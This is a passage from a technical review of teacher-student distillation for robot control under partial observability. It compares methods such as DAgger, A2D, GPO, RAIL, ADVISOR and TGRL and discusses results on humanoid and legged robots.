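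The second step is to apply the teacher to the decoded state. The student decodes the first state from the first observation, uses that to decode the second, and so on, taking the teacher's action each time. As long as every state has been decoded correctly, the student behaves exactly like the teacher. Suppose the decoder makes at least one error in no more than a fraction ε of the teacher's attempts, each attempt has H steps, and each step earns between 0 and 1. The student can then lose reward only in that fraction of attempts, and at most H in each, so

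J(student) ≥ J(teacher) − Hε

If each attempt lasts 100 steps and the decoder makes an error in 1% of attempts, the student loses at most 1 point out of a possible 100. But ε is the fraction of attempts that contain any error. If the decoder is wrong on 1% of steps, nearly every attempt could contain an error, and the bound would allow the student to lose nearly all 100 points. In terms of the error rate per step, the possible loss grows with H², as it does for behavior cloning.

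Cai and colleagues prove that the data and computing time distillation needs grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. Without access to the true state, any method needs data that grows exponentially with k in the worst case, where k is the number of recent observations needed to identify the state. In their small simulated tests, with two or three hidden states, distillation had the highest average reward in all eight problems that met the condition, though some of the margins were tiny.

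Few robots meet the condition exactly. A walking robot cannot determine the friction of the ground from its first reading, and the first image of a mug may not show its handle. The basic guarantee also depends on the number of distinct observations, which is extremely large for camera images. Cai and colleagues extend the guarantee to that case, but the extension relies on a supervised learner that generalizes well.

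Chen and colleagues had tried something close to this two-step procedure for driving. One network predicted the bird's-eye map from the camera image, and a second drove from the predicted map. The pair completed 32% of the routes in the new town and weather, or 62% when the training data included disturbed drives. The ordinary student completed all of them. The predicted maps were accurate on recorded drives but not on slightly unfamiliar images. Under the theorem, a student can succeed when its history determines the state, but a student that learns actions directly may still be the better design.

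### Whether these tasks are easy cases

Critics can reply that these successes owe more to the tasks than to the method. A driving camera shows most of the cars and lanes that matter, a legged robot can infer friction within a step or so of slipping, and VIRAL's objects sit on a table in front of the robot. If the history contains nearly everything the teacher acts on, the imitation gap should be small, and good results would be weak evidence that the method works on tasks where the history leaves the state uncertain.

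Supporters can accept much of this and still defend the recipe, because engineers have some control over what the history contains. ANYmal gained a depth sensor and a longer memory, and the humanoid in *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* received joystick commands in place of a reference motion. The student also needs only the part of the hidden state that changes the action. Lee and colleagues hypothesized that the student could at least partly recover the teacher's terrain code from the history, and partial recovery was enough for the robot to walk through mud and snow. If a robot cannot find out something it needs, every training method will suffer, so the resulting loss is no reason to prefer another method.

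This is a good defence for information that is either available or unobtainable, but it does not cover information the robot could obtain by doing something the teacher never does. Miki and colleagues describe a robot at the edge of a narrow cliff. The robot's viewpoint hides the drop, so the controller treats the ground as continuous and may step off. They suggest that a controller that estimated its own uncertainty could probe the ground with a foot. But their teacher receives the true terrain and has no reason to probe, so a student that only imitates it would be unlikely to learn to. The robots did not fall in the field, but that does not show how often they met such an edge.

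Some recent systems use privileged state without relying on imitation alone. The joystick-controlled humanoid's student trains for 28,000 iterations, and for the last 20,000 its loss gives reinforcement learning a weight of 0.9 and imitation a weight of 0.1. The four-legged robot in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) learns from the simulator's true values to estimate its velocity, foot heights and contacts. The value estimator also receives true values during reinforcement learning.

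## The view that the teacher should be limited to what the student can follow

A teacher with full information has no reason to be careful about hazards hidden only from its student. Warrington and colleagues built an example in CARLA in which a child runs out from behind a parked truck on half the trips. Their teacher, a hand-written controller, received the child's position. It slowed near the truck when there was a child and otherwise drove past at the speed limit. The student had only a forward camera, which could not show the child until the child stepped into the road. It learned to approach the truck at speed and had a high collision rate.

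Supporters of limiting the teacher say the problem is that engineers train it without accounting for what the student can sense. They would accept a lower-scoring teacher to get a better student. In the example of the hand that can look before reaching, the teacher scores 1.00 by reaching straight away, but its ideal distillate scores 0.68. A teacher that always looked first would score 0.95, and the student could copy it exactly and get the same score.

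### Training the teacher on its student's results

Warrington and colleagues' remedy, *adaptive asymmetric DAgger* (A2D), adds a step to DAgger. In each round the student acts in the simulator, reinforcement learning adjusts the teacher, and the student then imitates the adjusted teacher. Ordinary training would raise the teacher's own return. A2D instead raises the return of the ideal distillate π̄_T, which is the teacher's policy averaged over the belief:

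maximize E[Q(h, a)], with a drawn from π̄_T(· | h)

Here Q(h, a) is the expected return after history h if the next action is a and the student chooses all the later ones. Since the student also chose the actions in the data, the update to the teacher's parameters θ includes a ratio that corrects for the difference between the two policies:

∇J = E[ (π_T(a | s) / π_S(a | h)) · Q(h, a) · ∇ log π_T(a | s) ]

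Q depends on the history h, not on the hidden state s, so on the frozen lake the value of stepping onto the middle of the ice is an average over all the places where the weak patch might be. The teacher therefore learns to stay off the middle even when it can see that the ice there is sound.

Warrington and colleagues proved that A2D converges to the best deployable policy if the updates are exact and the networks are flexible enough. In practice they estimate Q from individual attempts, whose outcomes depend on the hidden state. This biases the update, though they report that the bias is small in most environments.

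A2D reached the best deployable score both on the frozen lake and in the task where a button reveals the hazard. It needed about as many simulator steps as reinforcement learning with the full state. In the driving scene it learned more slowly than plain imitation, but it avoided the collisions and earned more reward. On the lake, the divergence between teacher and student rose at first, as the teacher began to exploit its extra information, and then fell toward zero.

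*Guided policy optimization* (GPO), from Li and colleagues, trains the teacher to increase its own return but never lets it move far from the student's policy. In each round the teacher acts, reinforcement learning improves it, and the student imitates it. The teacher then resets to the student's policy before the next round, so that π_T(a | s) = π_S(a | h) in every state.

In the game where the left door pays 2 when it is correct and the right door pays 1, both policies might start by choosing left half the time. The larger reward produces a larger update, so after one round the teacher might choose left 60% of the time when left is correct and 45% of the time when right is correct. The student cannot tell these cases apart, so it learns the average, 52.5%, and the teacher resets to 52.5% in both. After many rounds, both policies always open the left door, which is the best deployable policy.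 Without the reset, the teacher would learn to open the correct door every time, and its student would go back to choosing at random.

Li and colleagues proved that with exact updates, this procedure changes the student in the same way as reinforcement learning applied directly to the student. They claim that GPO has an advantage in practice, where reinforcement learning updates are noisy, because it computes those updates for a network with clean, complete inputs and leaves the student with an easier supervised problem.

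Fully resetting the teacher in every round would waste some of its progress, so the two practical versions only keep its policy close to the student's. One penalizes the KL divergence between the policies, strengthening the penalty when the divergence exceeds a target and weakening it when the divergence falls well below that target. The other stops pushing the teacher's probability for an action further from the student's once the two differ by more than a set fraction.

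They tested GPO on simulated walking, running and swimming bodies, after removing joint velocities from the student's inputs and adding noise. The two practical versions generally scored highest, but both also train the student on reward. A version whose student only imitates solved the door games, but on the simulated bodies it generally scored below an *asymmetric actor-critic*. In that method, the policy learns from reward and only the value estimator receives privileged state. Limiting the teacher was therefore not enough on its own in those tasks. In a test on memory tasks, however, a GPO student trained only by imitation beat the asymmetric actor-critic.

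Li and colleagues' implementation of A2D did worse than GPO on the simulated bodies. They suggest this is because it limits how far the teacher moves in each update but never moves it back toward the student, so the gap between them keeps growing if the student fails to keep up.

### Penalizing actions the student cannot copy

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward whenever the student would act differently:

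maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − λ KL(π_T(· | sₜ) ‖ π_S(· | hₜ)) ) ]

The weight λ sets how much task reward the teacher should give up to agree with the student. As part of the reward, the penalty steers the teacher away from situations where the two would disagree. Its gradient also pulls the teacher's actions toward the student's in the situations the teacher does reach.

Computing the penalty exactly would require rendering an image for the student at every step of the teacher's training. Messikommer and colleagues avoid this with a *proxy student*, a small network that predicts the student's actions from the teacher's inputs. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, they rendered images in only 128 of 4,096 parallel scenes.

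They justify the penalty with a known bound on the teacher-student gap. If no reward exceeds r_max in size and the average KL divergence is at most ε, then

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2√2 · r_max · √ε / (1 − γ)²

This bound gives a reason to reduce the divergence, but it helps little in choosing λ. With γ = 0.99, any two policies differ in return by at most 200 r_max, and the bound is tighter than that only when ε is below 0.00005.

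The clearest demonstration is a grid maze with a safe path through lava, where only the teacher can tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher took the path, which earned extra reward, and its students failed. With the penalty, the teacher walked around the outside of the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

In the drawer task, the camera sits close to the arm, so the arm can hide the handle. Every teacher opened the drawer every time. Students succeeded in 88% of attempts when the teacher was trained with the penalty and its gradient, 61% with the same networks but without the penalty or gradient, and 34% with DAgger. One penalized teacher learned to grasp the handle from above, and another lowered part of the arm so that the handle stayed in view. Removing only the reward penalty reduced student success to 74%, while removing only the gradient reduced it to 47%,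 so most of the benefit came from the gradient, which pulls the teacher's actions toward the student's.

The third task was flying a quadrotor between pillars with a forward camera. The student succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 38% without the penalty and its gradient, and 8% with DAgger. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the 38% varied by 11 points between runs, so the 8-point improvement could be chance. The change in behavior was larger. The camera pointed an average of 32 degrees away from the direction of flight, compared with 63 without the penalty.

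### Hiding what the student cannot know

A penalized teacher still receives the privileged facts and has to learn not to use them. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, May 2026) removes those facts before they reach the teacher's policy. One encoder turns the teacher's inputs into a code u, and another turns the student's inputs into a code v of the same length. A single policy network trains on u and receives v when the robot is deployed, so no separate imitation phase is needed.

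The encoders learn by a matching exercise. The simulator supplies N pairs of codes, each pair from a single moment. Given one teacher code, the encoders should make it easy to pick out the student code from the same moment among all N, and vice versa:

L_match = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·vᵢ/τ) ) ]

All codes have length 1, so uᵢ·vᵢ is largest when the two codes are identical. The learned number τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches from near misses. This is a *contrastive* loss, which pulls matching codes together and pushes the others apart.

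A fact that appears in both inputs, such as an obstacle in front of the camera, helps the encoders match the two inputs, so they keep it. A fact that only the teacher receives changes u in ways that v cannot match, so the encoders tend to drop it. Without the mismatched pairs, the encoders could drop everything and still agree perfectly by outputting the same constant. Moments one step apart also count as mismatched, which preserves the small differences that a policy needs for fine control.

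Two further losses support the matching. An alignment loss makes each pair of codes nearly identical, because a policy can react strongly to small differences in its input. A stability loss discourages encoder changes that would alter the current policy's behavior. The policy's reward gradient never reaches the encoders, because it would train them to encode the useful private facts again.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) tested this approach on four tasks. In Corners, the agent has to find which corner of a grid is the target. In TunnelVision, it crosses a grid of obstacles but sees only the three cells in front of it. In CollectHealth, it gathers five boxes in a room, seeing through a first-person camera. In QuarterCheetah, a simulated running robot receives only the right half of each image. The table gives the students' scores, which are success rates for Corners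 and TunnelVision, the share of boxes collected for CollectHealth, and the return for QuarterCheetah.

| How the student learned | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Student-informed teacher | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| Reward alone, from the student's inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |
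| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |

RAIL's students scored within 0.01 of their teachers on the first three tasks and within 5% on the fourth. Its teachers lost almost no performance, and on QuarterCheetah RAIL's teacher outscored the ordinary one, 2,628 to 2,187. That comparison may overstate RAIL's advantage, because Mammadov and colleagues cut the ordinary teacher's learning rate to a fifteenth of the standard rate, at which its training was unstable. They did the same for the student trained on reward alone. The two grid tasks show that RAIL can avoid the imitation gap, but reinforcement learning on the student's inputs also solved them, so they don't show that RAIL is needed there.

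When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward gradient reach the encoders, TunnelVision teachers still succeeded 99% of the time, but their students' success rate fell to 18%. They also trained a separate network to recover facts from the codes. In Corners, it recovered the agent's position every time, but its accuracy on the target corner was 25.4%, compared with 25% for chance.

The theory behind the matching exercise assumes that each input splits into a shared part and a private part, and that the private parts are unrelated once the shared part is fixed. Mammadov and colleagues say earlier work shows that the contrastive loss recovers exactly the shared part under those conditions. A noisy sensor violates the first assumption. For the hand whose camera is right 80% of the time, the object's true side is neither fully shared nor fully private. Knowing the side helps to match the codes,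 so the teacher's code would probably still distinguish left from right. The teacher would then reach for the true side, and its student would be no better off than before. The four tasks mostly hide information completely instead of making it noisy, so they do not test this case. RAIL has no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce the teacher's policy.

### Training the teacher with motor noise

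Song and colleagues added noise to the teacher's motor commands, a method that needs no student during the teacher's training. They tried five noise levels, from 0.1 to 0.5. The teacher trained at 0.2 practised in the same conditions its student would face, but some teachers trained with more noise produced better students.

Adding noise to a teacher's actions after training would be simpler, but a plan that was best when later actions were precise may not be best when they are noisy. A teacher that trains with noise can adjust its whole plan. Song and colleagues use robustness to motor noise as a proxy for robustness to poor observations, but the two may not match closely. The benefit also depended on the student's environment having some motor noise.

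Noise could also make the teacher more cautious. The frozen-lake teacher earns 10.66 on average by crossing the ice and would earn 4 by walking around. It scores roughly 120 points lower when it falls through than when it reaches the goal. If random slips made it fall on more than about one crossing in 18, it would do better to walk around, which is also the student's best policy. Nobody has run this version of the task, and the right amount of noise would depend on the lake's layout.

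### Which teachers learn to look

A teacher will learn information-gathering behavior for its student to copy only if that behavior improves the score the teacher trains on. Motor noise does not create this incentive, because a teacher whose movements are noisy still gains nothing from moving the camera. Song and colleagues left tasks that require information-gathering for future work.

A2D can train the teacher to take actions that give the student information, because the teacher's update depends on how well the student does. In the button task, a student that has pressed the button goes on to avoid the hazard, which raises the Q-value of pressing. The teacher therefore learns to press the button, even though it gains no new information by doing so.

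GPO reaches the same result through its resets. Li and colleagues tested it on a game in which opening the correct door gives a reward of 1, and listening reduces the reward by 0.1 but reveals which door is correct. The teacher already knows, so for it, opening the correct door is worth 1 and listening first is worth only 0.9. Its update therefore favours opening whichever door is correct. Averaged over both cases, opening either door is worth 0.5, while listening is worth 0.9 once the student has learned to use what it hears. The student therefore moves toward listening, and the reset moves the teacher the same way. All versions of GPO learned to listen, including the one whose student only imitates.

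RAIL makes looking around useful to the teacher itself. In TunnelVision, the teacher's encoder receives all the surrounding cells but learns to pass on only the cells in front of the agent, so the teacher has to turn before its policy can use the others. This works only if the teacher's inputs include whatever determines the student's view, such as the direction the agent faces.

A disagreement penalty can make the teacher look, but only if its weight, λ, is set correctly. For the hand, a look lowers the reward by 0.05 and removes a KL divergence of 0.72 bits, or 0.50 nats, the unit these losses normally use. Looking is therefore worthwhile for the teacher only when λ is above about 0.1. Early in training, if the student looks only 1% of the time, a teacher that suddenly always looked would incur a divergence of 4.6 nats, a penalty of 0.46 at λ = 0.1. The teacher therefore has to increase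 its looking gradually while the student catches up. The quadrotor's better camera angle and the 74% success rate in TunnelVision, where DAgger reached 15%, show that a penalty can encourage looking. In CollectHealth, however, the penalized teacher's students collected fewer boxes than DAgger's.

All of these methods also depend on the student trying the useful action, because a student that never presses the button can't learn the value of pressing it. Warrington and colleagues found that A2D often benefited from a larger bonus for varied actions.

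### What the limit costs

Researchers originally used privileged teachers because the teacher's problem is much easier than the student's. A teacher limited to what the student can know has to solve much the same problem as the student, including searching for information and planning under uncertainty. Li and colleagues' proof shows this directly, since in the ideal case their method is reinforcement learning on the student. Song and colleagues warn that finding a near-optimal policy can be intractable in the worst case, which also applies to a limited teacher.

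The limited teacher still benefits from compact, clean inputs. On QuarterCheetah, RAIL trained in about four hours, while reinforcement learning from images took seven for the same number of simulator steps. But RAIL pairs the teacher's observations with the student's images throughout training, so it loses part of the benefit of a teacher that needs no rendering. It can recover some of that benefit on later tasks. Mammadov and colleagues froze the encoders after one task and trained a new policy for a second task from the teacher's inputs alone. When the second task was to collect rubber ducks and leave the health boxes in a room, the student scored 0.83 without any new images, compared with 0.84 when they retrained everything.

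The student's limited memory also causes problems. On a hard recall task, both practical versions of GPO scored below plain reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues found that a looser limit on the teacher helped in easy memory tasks but hurt in hard ones. When the student's recurrent network lost a fact it needed, the teacher moved on to behavior the student could no longer follow.

Penalties can also lead a teacher to reduce disagreement by performing worse. Suppose the hand can only reach, and its teacher receives the object's position but not the camera reading. With a light penalty, the teacher reaches for the object and the ideal distillate scores 0.68. With a very heavy penalty, the teacher does best by reaching in nearly the same way wherever the object is. The student can copy that almost perfectly, and both score about 0.50. Following the camera would score 0.80 with no disagreement,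 but this teacher can't do that without the camera reading. Li and colleagues avoid this particular problem by giving their teacher the student's observations along with the privileged state.

Something similar seems to have happened on QuarterCheetah, where the penalized teacher scored 963 and the ordinary one 2,187. Even when the student received the whole image, the penalized teacher reached only 1,865, so the penalty still reduced reward when the teacher had much less private information.

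Mammadov and colleagues consider the penalty's weight sensitive and specific to each task, while Messikommer and colleagues report that their method is robust to it. Both can be right, since average success in the drawer task stayed between 77% and 95% as the weight varied fourfold, but the weight was 1.9 for the maze and 0.05 for the drawer. An engineer may therefore have to search for a suitable weight on each new task, training another teacher and student for every trial.

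All of these comparisons took place in simulation, and limited teachers do not yet have field results to compare with those of ordinary two-phase distillation. The limit is also unnecessary in some tasks. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students in Corners, TunnelVision and CollectHealth the same inputs as their teachers, behavior cloning and DAgger both scored 1.00 on all three.

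## The view that the student must go on learning from reward

A robot hand with touch sensors and no camera has to run its fingers along a pen to find out which way the pen is pointing. A teacher that receives the pen's pose from the simulator can start turning it at once, so its actions contain no examples of feeling for the pen. In *TGRL*, Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated hand on this task. The teacher succeeded in 78% of attempts. A student that only imitated the teacher succeeded in 54%, one that learned only from reward in 47%, and one that learned from both in 73%.

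Supporters of this view conclude that imitation is useful early in training but not enough by itself. The student quickly learns roughly how to do the task by imitating the teacher, but it can learn behavior the teacher never needed only from reward earned while acting on its own inputs. Supporters therefore leave the teacher unchanged and let the student depart from it where doing so increases reward. They still have to work out how much weight to give the teacher, and when.

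### Weighing the teacher against the reward

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the student's reward whenever it takes an action that the teacher would rarely take:

maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + α log π_T(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

The logarithm is zero when the teacher would certainly take the same action and very negative when it almost never would. The weight α sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Messikommer and colleagues used a similar penalty but applied it to the teacher.

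A fixed penalty weight α can rule out the behavior that reward is supposed to teach. For example, the hand gives up 0.05 of its reward if it looks before it reaches. Its teacher never looks, which would make the penalty for looking infinite, so Shenfeld and colleagues cap it at c. Looking first earns 0.95 and incurs the penalty once, for a total of 0.95 − αc. Following the camera earns 0.80 and incurs the penalty only on the 20% of reaches that go to the wrong side, for a total of 0.80 − 0.2αc. Looking is therefore better only if αc is below about 0.19. Above that, the student does better by not looking, however long it trains. Developers can anneal the weight toward zero during training, but then they have to find a good schedule for each task.

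ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues proposed for their corridor and door tasks, sets a separate weight w for each situation:

L = w · CE(π_T, π_S) + (1 − w) · L_reward

w = exp(−κ KL(π_T ‖ π_aux))

CE is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, an imitation loss minimized by the same student as the KL loss. L_reward is an ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The auxiliary policy π_aux is a second output on the student's network that learns only by imitation. The student imitates where π_aux reproduces the teacher's action well, because w is close to 1 there, and learns from reward where π_aux can't and w falls. The constant κ sets how fast w falls.

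For the hand with one camera frame, π_aux learns to assign 80% probability to the side the camera indicates. With κ = 4, w is 0.8⁴ = 0.41 when the object is on that side and 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 when it isn't. Cases where the camera was wrong therefore add almost nothing to the imitation loss, so minimising it now pushes the student to follow the camera rather than copy the teacher's 80–20 split.

On Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible, while the best of the other combinations of imitation and reward scored −0.17. Students trained on reward alone never found the code, so the teacher's labels must have helped. They probably helped because the code never changes, so a student that has chosen the coded door can copy any advice about what to enter.

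Weihs and colleagues also tested ADVISOR in simulated homes, where an agent with a camera had to reach a given position or find a given kind of object. The table shows success rates after a tenth of training and at the end.

| How the agent learned | Position, 10% | Position, end | Object, 10% | Object, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 54.7% | 79.0% | 11.1% | 31.6% |
| Imitation alone | 35.5% | 76.7% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
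| Fixed mixture | 56.7% | 78.2% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 67.3% | 88.2% | 22.7% | 29.9% |

ADVISOR learned fastest on both tasks, but by the end of training on the object search, reward alone did slightly better. The fixed mixture finished well below reward alone on that task, so learning from a teacher can be worse than having no teacher if the teacher's signal is badly weighted.

ADVISOR's weight depends on whether the student can copy the teacher at the current step, so the shift away from imitation sometimes comes too late. Shenfeld and colleagues tested it in a maze version of Warrington and colleagues' button task, where pressing a button reveals which way to turn at a fork. The student can copy the teacher perfectly until the fork, so ADVISOR trains it to imitate up to that point, but it must leave the teacher's route earlier to press the button. ADVISOR did about as well as pure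 imitation, which reaches the goal half the time.

Their own method, TGRL, sets one weight for the whole task by comparing the student with a second policy, π_R, that learns from reward alone. The student has to earn at least as much task reward as π_R. A multiplier λ, which can't go below zero, enforces this and changes the teacher's weight from α to α/(1 + λ). After each round,

λ ← λ − μ [ J(π_S) − J(π_R) ]

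where J is the expected task return and μ is a step size. If the student is ahead of π_R, the teacher is evidently helping, so λ falls and the teacher's weight rises. If π_R is ahead, λ grows and the weight shrinks; at λ = 3 it is a quarter of α. Each policy collects half the attempts and both learn from all of them.

In the pen task, the teacher's weight started high and fell during training, which worked better than any fixed weight Shenfeld and colleagues tried. In the button maze, the student reached the goal every time, even with a teacher that succeeded in only 40% of attempts. The method is weaker when π_R learns nothing, because any student then satisfies the constraint and the teacher keeps its full weight, however good or bad it is. In a maze with lava, where training on reward alone never succeeded, a teacher with a 40% success rate produced a student with a 65% success rate.

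### Opening doors

The student can also continue training on reward after distillation. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with DoorMan, a system that lets a Unitree G1 humanoid open doors and walk through them using colour images and its own joint and motion sensors. The robot has to find the handle with a camera that moves as it walks, turn the handle against a spring, and follow the door's arc without losing its balance.

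The teacher received the robot's position relative to the door, each hand's position relative to the handle, the contact forces on the hands and the robot's true velocity. Its reward divided the task into six stages, from walking up to the door to passing through it. Early attempts to grasp the handle were clumsy and incurred penalties, so the teacher learned to avoid the handle. The team fixed this by saving the simulator's state whenever an attempt entered a new stage and starting some later attempts from those states. With 100 saved states, the teacher reached every stage within about 1,700 training iterations, but without any it never learned to grasp the handle.

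The student, which had an image network and a recurrent memory, learned by DAgger on randomly generated doors with varied materials and lighting. Its success rate stalled at 50–70%, while the teachers reached 80–90%.

The team then fine-tuned the student with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). GRPO runs the current policy several times and scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its return lies above or below the group's average. It then makes the actions in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable, while limiting how far the policy can shift in one update. In symbols, attempt i with return Rᵢ gets the score

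Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The return was mostly a binary success reward, with small penalties for fast or jerky motion. If 60% of the attempts in a group succeed, each success scores about +0.8 and each failure about −1.2. If every attempt fails, the success reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so the method needs a student that already succeeds sometimes, which distillation provides.

After fine-tuning, the student succeeded in 85.8% of simulated trials on lever doors that open away from the robot, 80.8% on lever doors that open toward it, and 85.0% on push-bar doors, with 120 unseen doors of each kind. Fine-tuning recovered most of the earlier loss with the same camera and memory, so missing information can't explain the recovered part, although Xue and colleagues had read the earlier stall as a sign of a "non-recoverable observability gap". The experiment doesn't rule out that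 better imitation training would also have recovered some of the loss.

The fine-tuned student kept the handle near the centre of its view and adjusted its hands so that it could still see what it was manipulating. The teacher had never demonstrated this, since it received the handle's position directly. Supporters of learning from reward would predict this behavior, but the team did not measure how often it occurred or how much it contributed to success.

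On real doors the robot succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert human operators using the same whole-body controller and 60% for novices. The lead over the experts is too small to mean much, but the robot was also faster than both groups. Training on varied images mattered a great deal. Without any variation in appearance, success on unseen simulated doors was only 5–20%.

### Keeping what distillation taught

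Fine-tuning can ruin a good student within a few updates. PPO, the usual algorithm, compares the return that followed an action with a value estimator's prediction, and after distillation that estimator is often untrained. Suppose it predicts 5 everywhere. A competent attempt from an easy start gets a return of 9, and an equally competent one from a hard start gets 2. PPO then reinforces the actions in the first attempt and discourages those in the second, although neither attempt was better or worse than usual for its start. GRPO has no value estimator, but it gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

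Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Athena-WBC* by training the value estimator first. Their controller makes an 80 kg humanoid follow recorded human motions, and its student learned from three privileged teachers: a general one, one for fast motions and one for balance. They began fine-tuning with a *critic warm-up*, in which they froze the student and trained only the estimator. They added random noise to the frozen student's actions so that the estimator also learned the value of situations slightly off the student's usual path. Then they gradually unfroze the student and continued with ordinary PPO.

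On a set of difficult motions held out from training, the success rate rose from 92.95% to 94.89%. On balance motions from the training set, it fell from 94.73% to 92.55%, so the student lost some of what the balance teacher had taught it. The student's actions also changed more abruptly from step to step. Jiang and colleagues did not run fine-tuning without the warm-up, so the warm-up's contribution is unmeasured. They also report no systematic tests on the real robot.

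PRISM, the joystick-controlled humanoid from *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, protects its student differently, by keeping the imitation loss throughout:

L = λ L_PPO + (1 − λ) L_DAgger

In PRISM, λ rises during training and then stays at 0.9. The schedule comes from *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which a humanoid climbs obstacles almost as tall as itself. Imitation counts most at the start, which gives the value estimator time to learn before reward has much influence. That probably matters for PRISM, because its released student started with an earlier student's policy but an untrained estimator. The estimator also receives the true object and robot states, which the student does not.

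The influence of reward depends on the size of each loss as well as its weight, so a final weight of 0.9 doesn't necessarily give reward 90% of the influence. The imitation term also never disappears, so it keeps discouraging useful actions that the teacher avoids. Athena-WBC's student no longer has this problem once fine-tuning begins, but nothing then corrects it if it forgets a motion.

On the real robot, PRISM's student picked up and carried unseen boxes, bins, barrels and balls in 55 of 60 trials. It did the same with kinds of objects that were not in its training videos in 32 of 40 trials. The team did not compare the mixture with imitation alone or with imitation followed by reward, so these results don't show which arrangement is better.

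A third humanoid system, *ULTRA* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), does report results with and without reward. Some of its parallel simulators continued distillation while the others trained the same student on task success, with shifted starting positions and goals. For familiar goals, success rose from 16 to 19 out of 20 with a depth camera, and from 14 to 16 when the student received the object's position instead. For unfamiliar goals, it rose from 5 to 9 and from 4 to 12, respectively. Only the last increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on unfamiliar goals may have little to do with hidden state, since the student practiced during the reward phase with starting positions and goals that the teacher's recorded motions did not cover.

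### Consulting the teacher only when it helps

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, argue that the student can learn more from an unchanged teacher by using it more selectively. They propose two methods. In one, the student learns by imitation but queries the teacher only when it needs a correction. In the other, the student learns from reward, and the method favours starting its attempts from states where it can recover using its own observations. They tested both in simulation and on real robots, and report faster training and better final performance than standard teacher-student methods.

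The corridor task shows why the timing of a query matters. The teacher's advice does harm only while neither end is in view. Once the student has reached one end and found no goal there, the advice is to turn back, which the student can learn. Querying the teacher only after that point removes the harmful labels.

It doesn't supply a replacement for them, though. The student still has to learn to pick a direction and keep going, and a teacher that walks straight to the goal can't teach that, however cleverly the student queries it. Reward can, and starting some attempts near the end of the corridor would make it much easier for the student to discover the benefit of turning back. DoorMan's saved states served a similar purpose for its teacher.

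### What fine-tuning costs and where it can fail

Fine-tuning on images uses up some of the computation saved by training the teacher without them, and the student learns much less from each rendered step than it does by imitation. At DoorMan's 50 actions per second, a 20-second attempt provides 1,000 target actions for DAgger but only one success-or-failure signal for GRPO. Still, DAgger already needs rendered images from the student's own attempts, so fine-tuning adds more rendering rather than a new kind of computation, and a student that starts at 50–70% success produces informative attempts from the beginning. Xue and colleagues don't report how much computation their fine-tuning used to achieve its extra points of success.

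A second worry is that reward training will find behavior that works only in the simulator. Distillation offers only partial protection, because the teacher trained on reward in the same simulator and may have learned such tricks itself, as when Yin and colleagues' teachers dropped a peg and caught it. Fine-tuning the student on reward adds another risk, because its vision could come to rely on rendering details that no real camera reproduces. DoorMan shows no obvious sign of this, as its 83% success on real doors is close to its average of 84% in simulation. Athena-WBC's rougher actions are more worrying, since real motors may tolerate them less well than simulated motors do.

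The student can also learn from reward on the real robot instead of in the simulator. *RAPID* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distilled large pretrained robot policies into small students, then improved the students on a real humanoid using reward and human corrections. After about an hour of post-training per task, the students averaged 90% success on four household tasks, compared with 21% for the original policies. The teachers had no privileged state, so this isn't evidence about the imitation gap. It does suggest that reward training on real hardware can be short when the student starts with a useful policy and a person can intervene.

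The most serious difficulty for this view is that a distilled student may never try the behavior it needs. Suppose the hand's student looks before reaching only once in 1,000 attempts, and GRPO compares attempts in groups of 64. Only about 6% of groups would then include an attempt with a look, and the student would have had almost no practice using what it sees. If it still reaches to the correct side 68% of the time after looking, it scores 0.63, compared with 0.68 without looking, so the update makes looking even rarer. Meanwhile, the student will learn from reward to follow the camera, which scores 0.80. Once it has learned this, looking improves its score only if it chooses correctly more than 85% of the time after looking.

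Shenfeld and colleagues describe this as a local minimum, because if the student has to move far from the teacher, the policies in between may do worse than the one it started with. They suggest adding a reward for exploration. Weihs and colleagues go further and consider starting from imitation strictly worse than starting from scratch in Poisoned Doors, because the student must first unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find a long code by chance.

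Keeping a door handle in view is much easier to discover. A robot that turns its body slightly and sees the handle a little better may succeed slightly more often, so each small change can be rewarded. DoorMan is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can improve a strategy the student already has. TGRL's success in the button maze is better evidence that a student can find strategies far from anything the teacher does, and half of the attempts there came from a policy that had never imitated the teacher.

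## The view that the deployed policy should be trained directly on reward

In the button maze, half of TGRL's attempts came from a policy that had never imitated a teacher. Supporters of direct training would use only that policy when a teacher's actions depend on facts the student lacks. The deployed policy then acts from its own sensors from the start of training, so it doesn't have to unlearn behavior that works only with information it lacks. Supporters still use privileged state, but only to evaluate actions the policy has already chosen.

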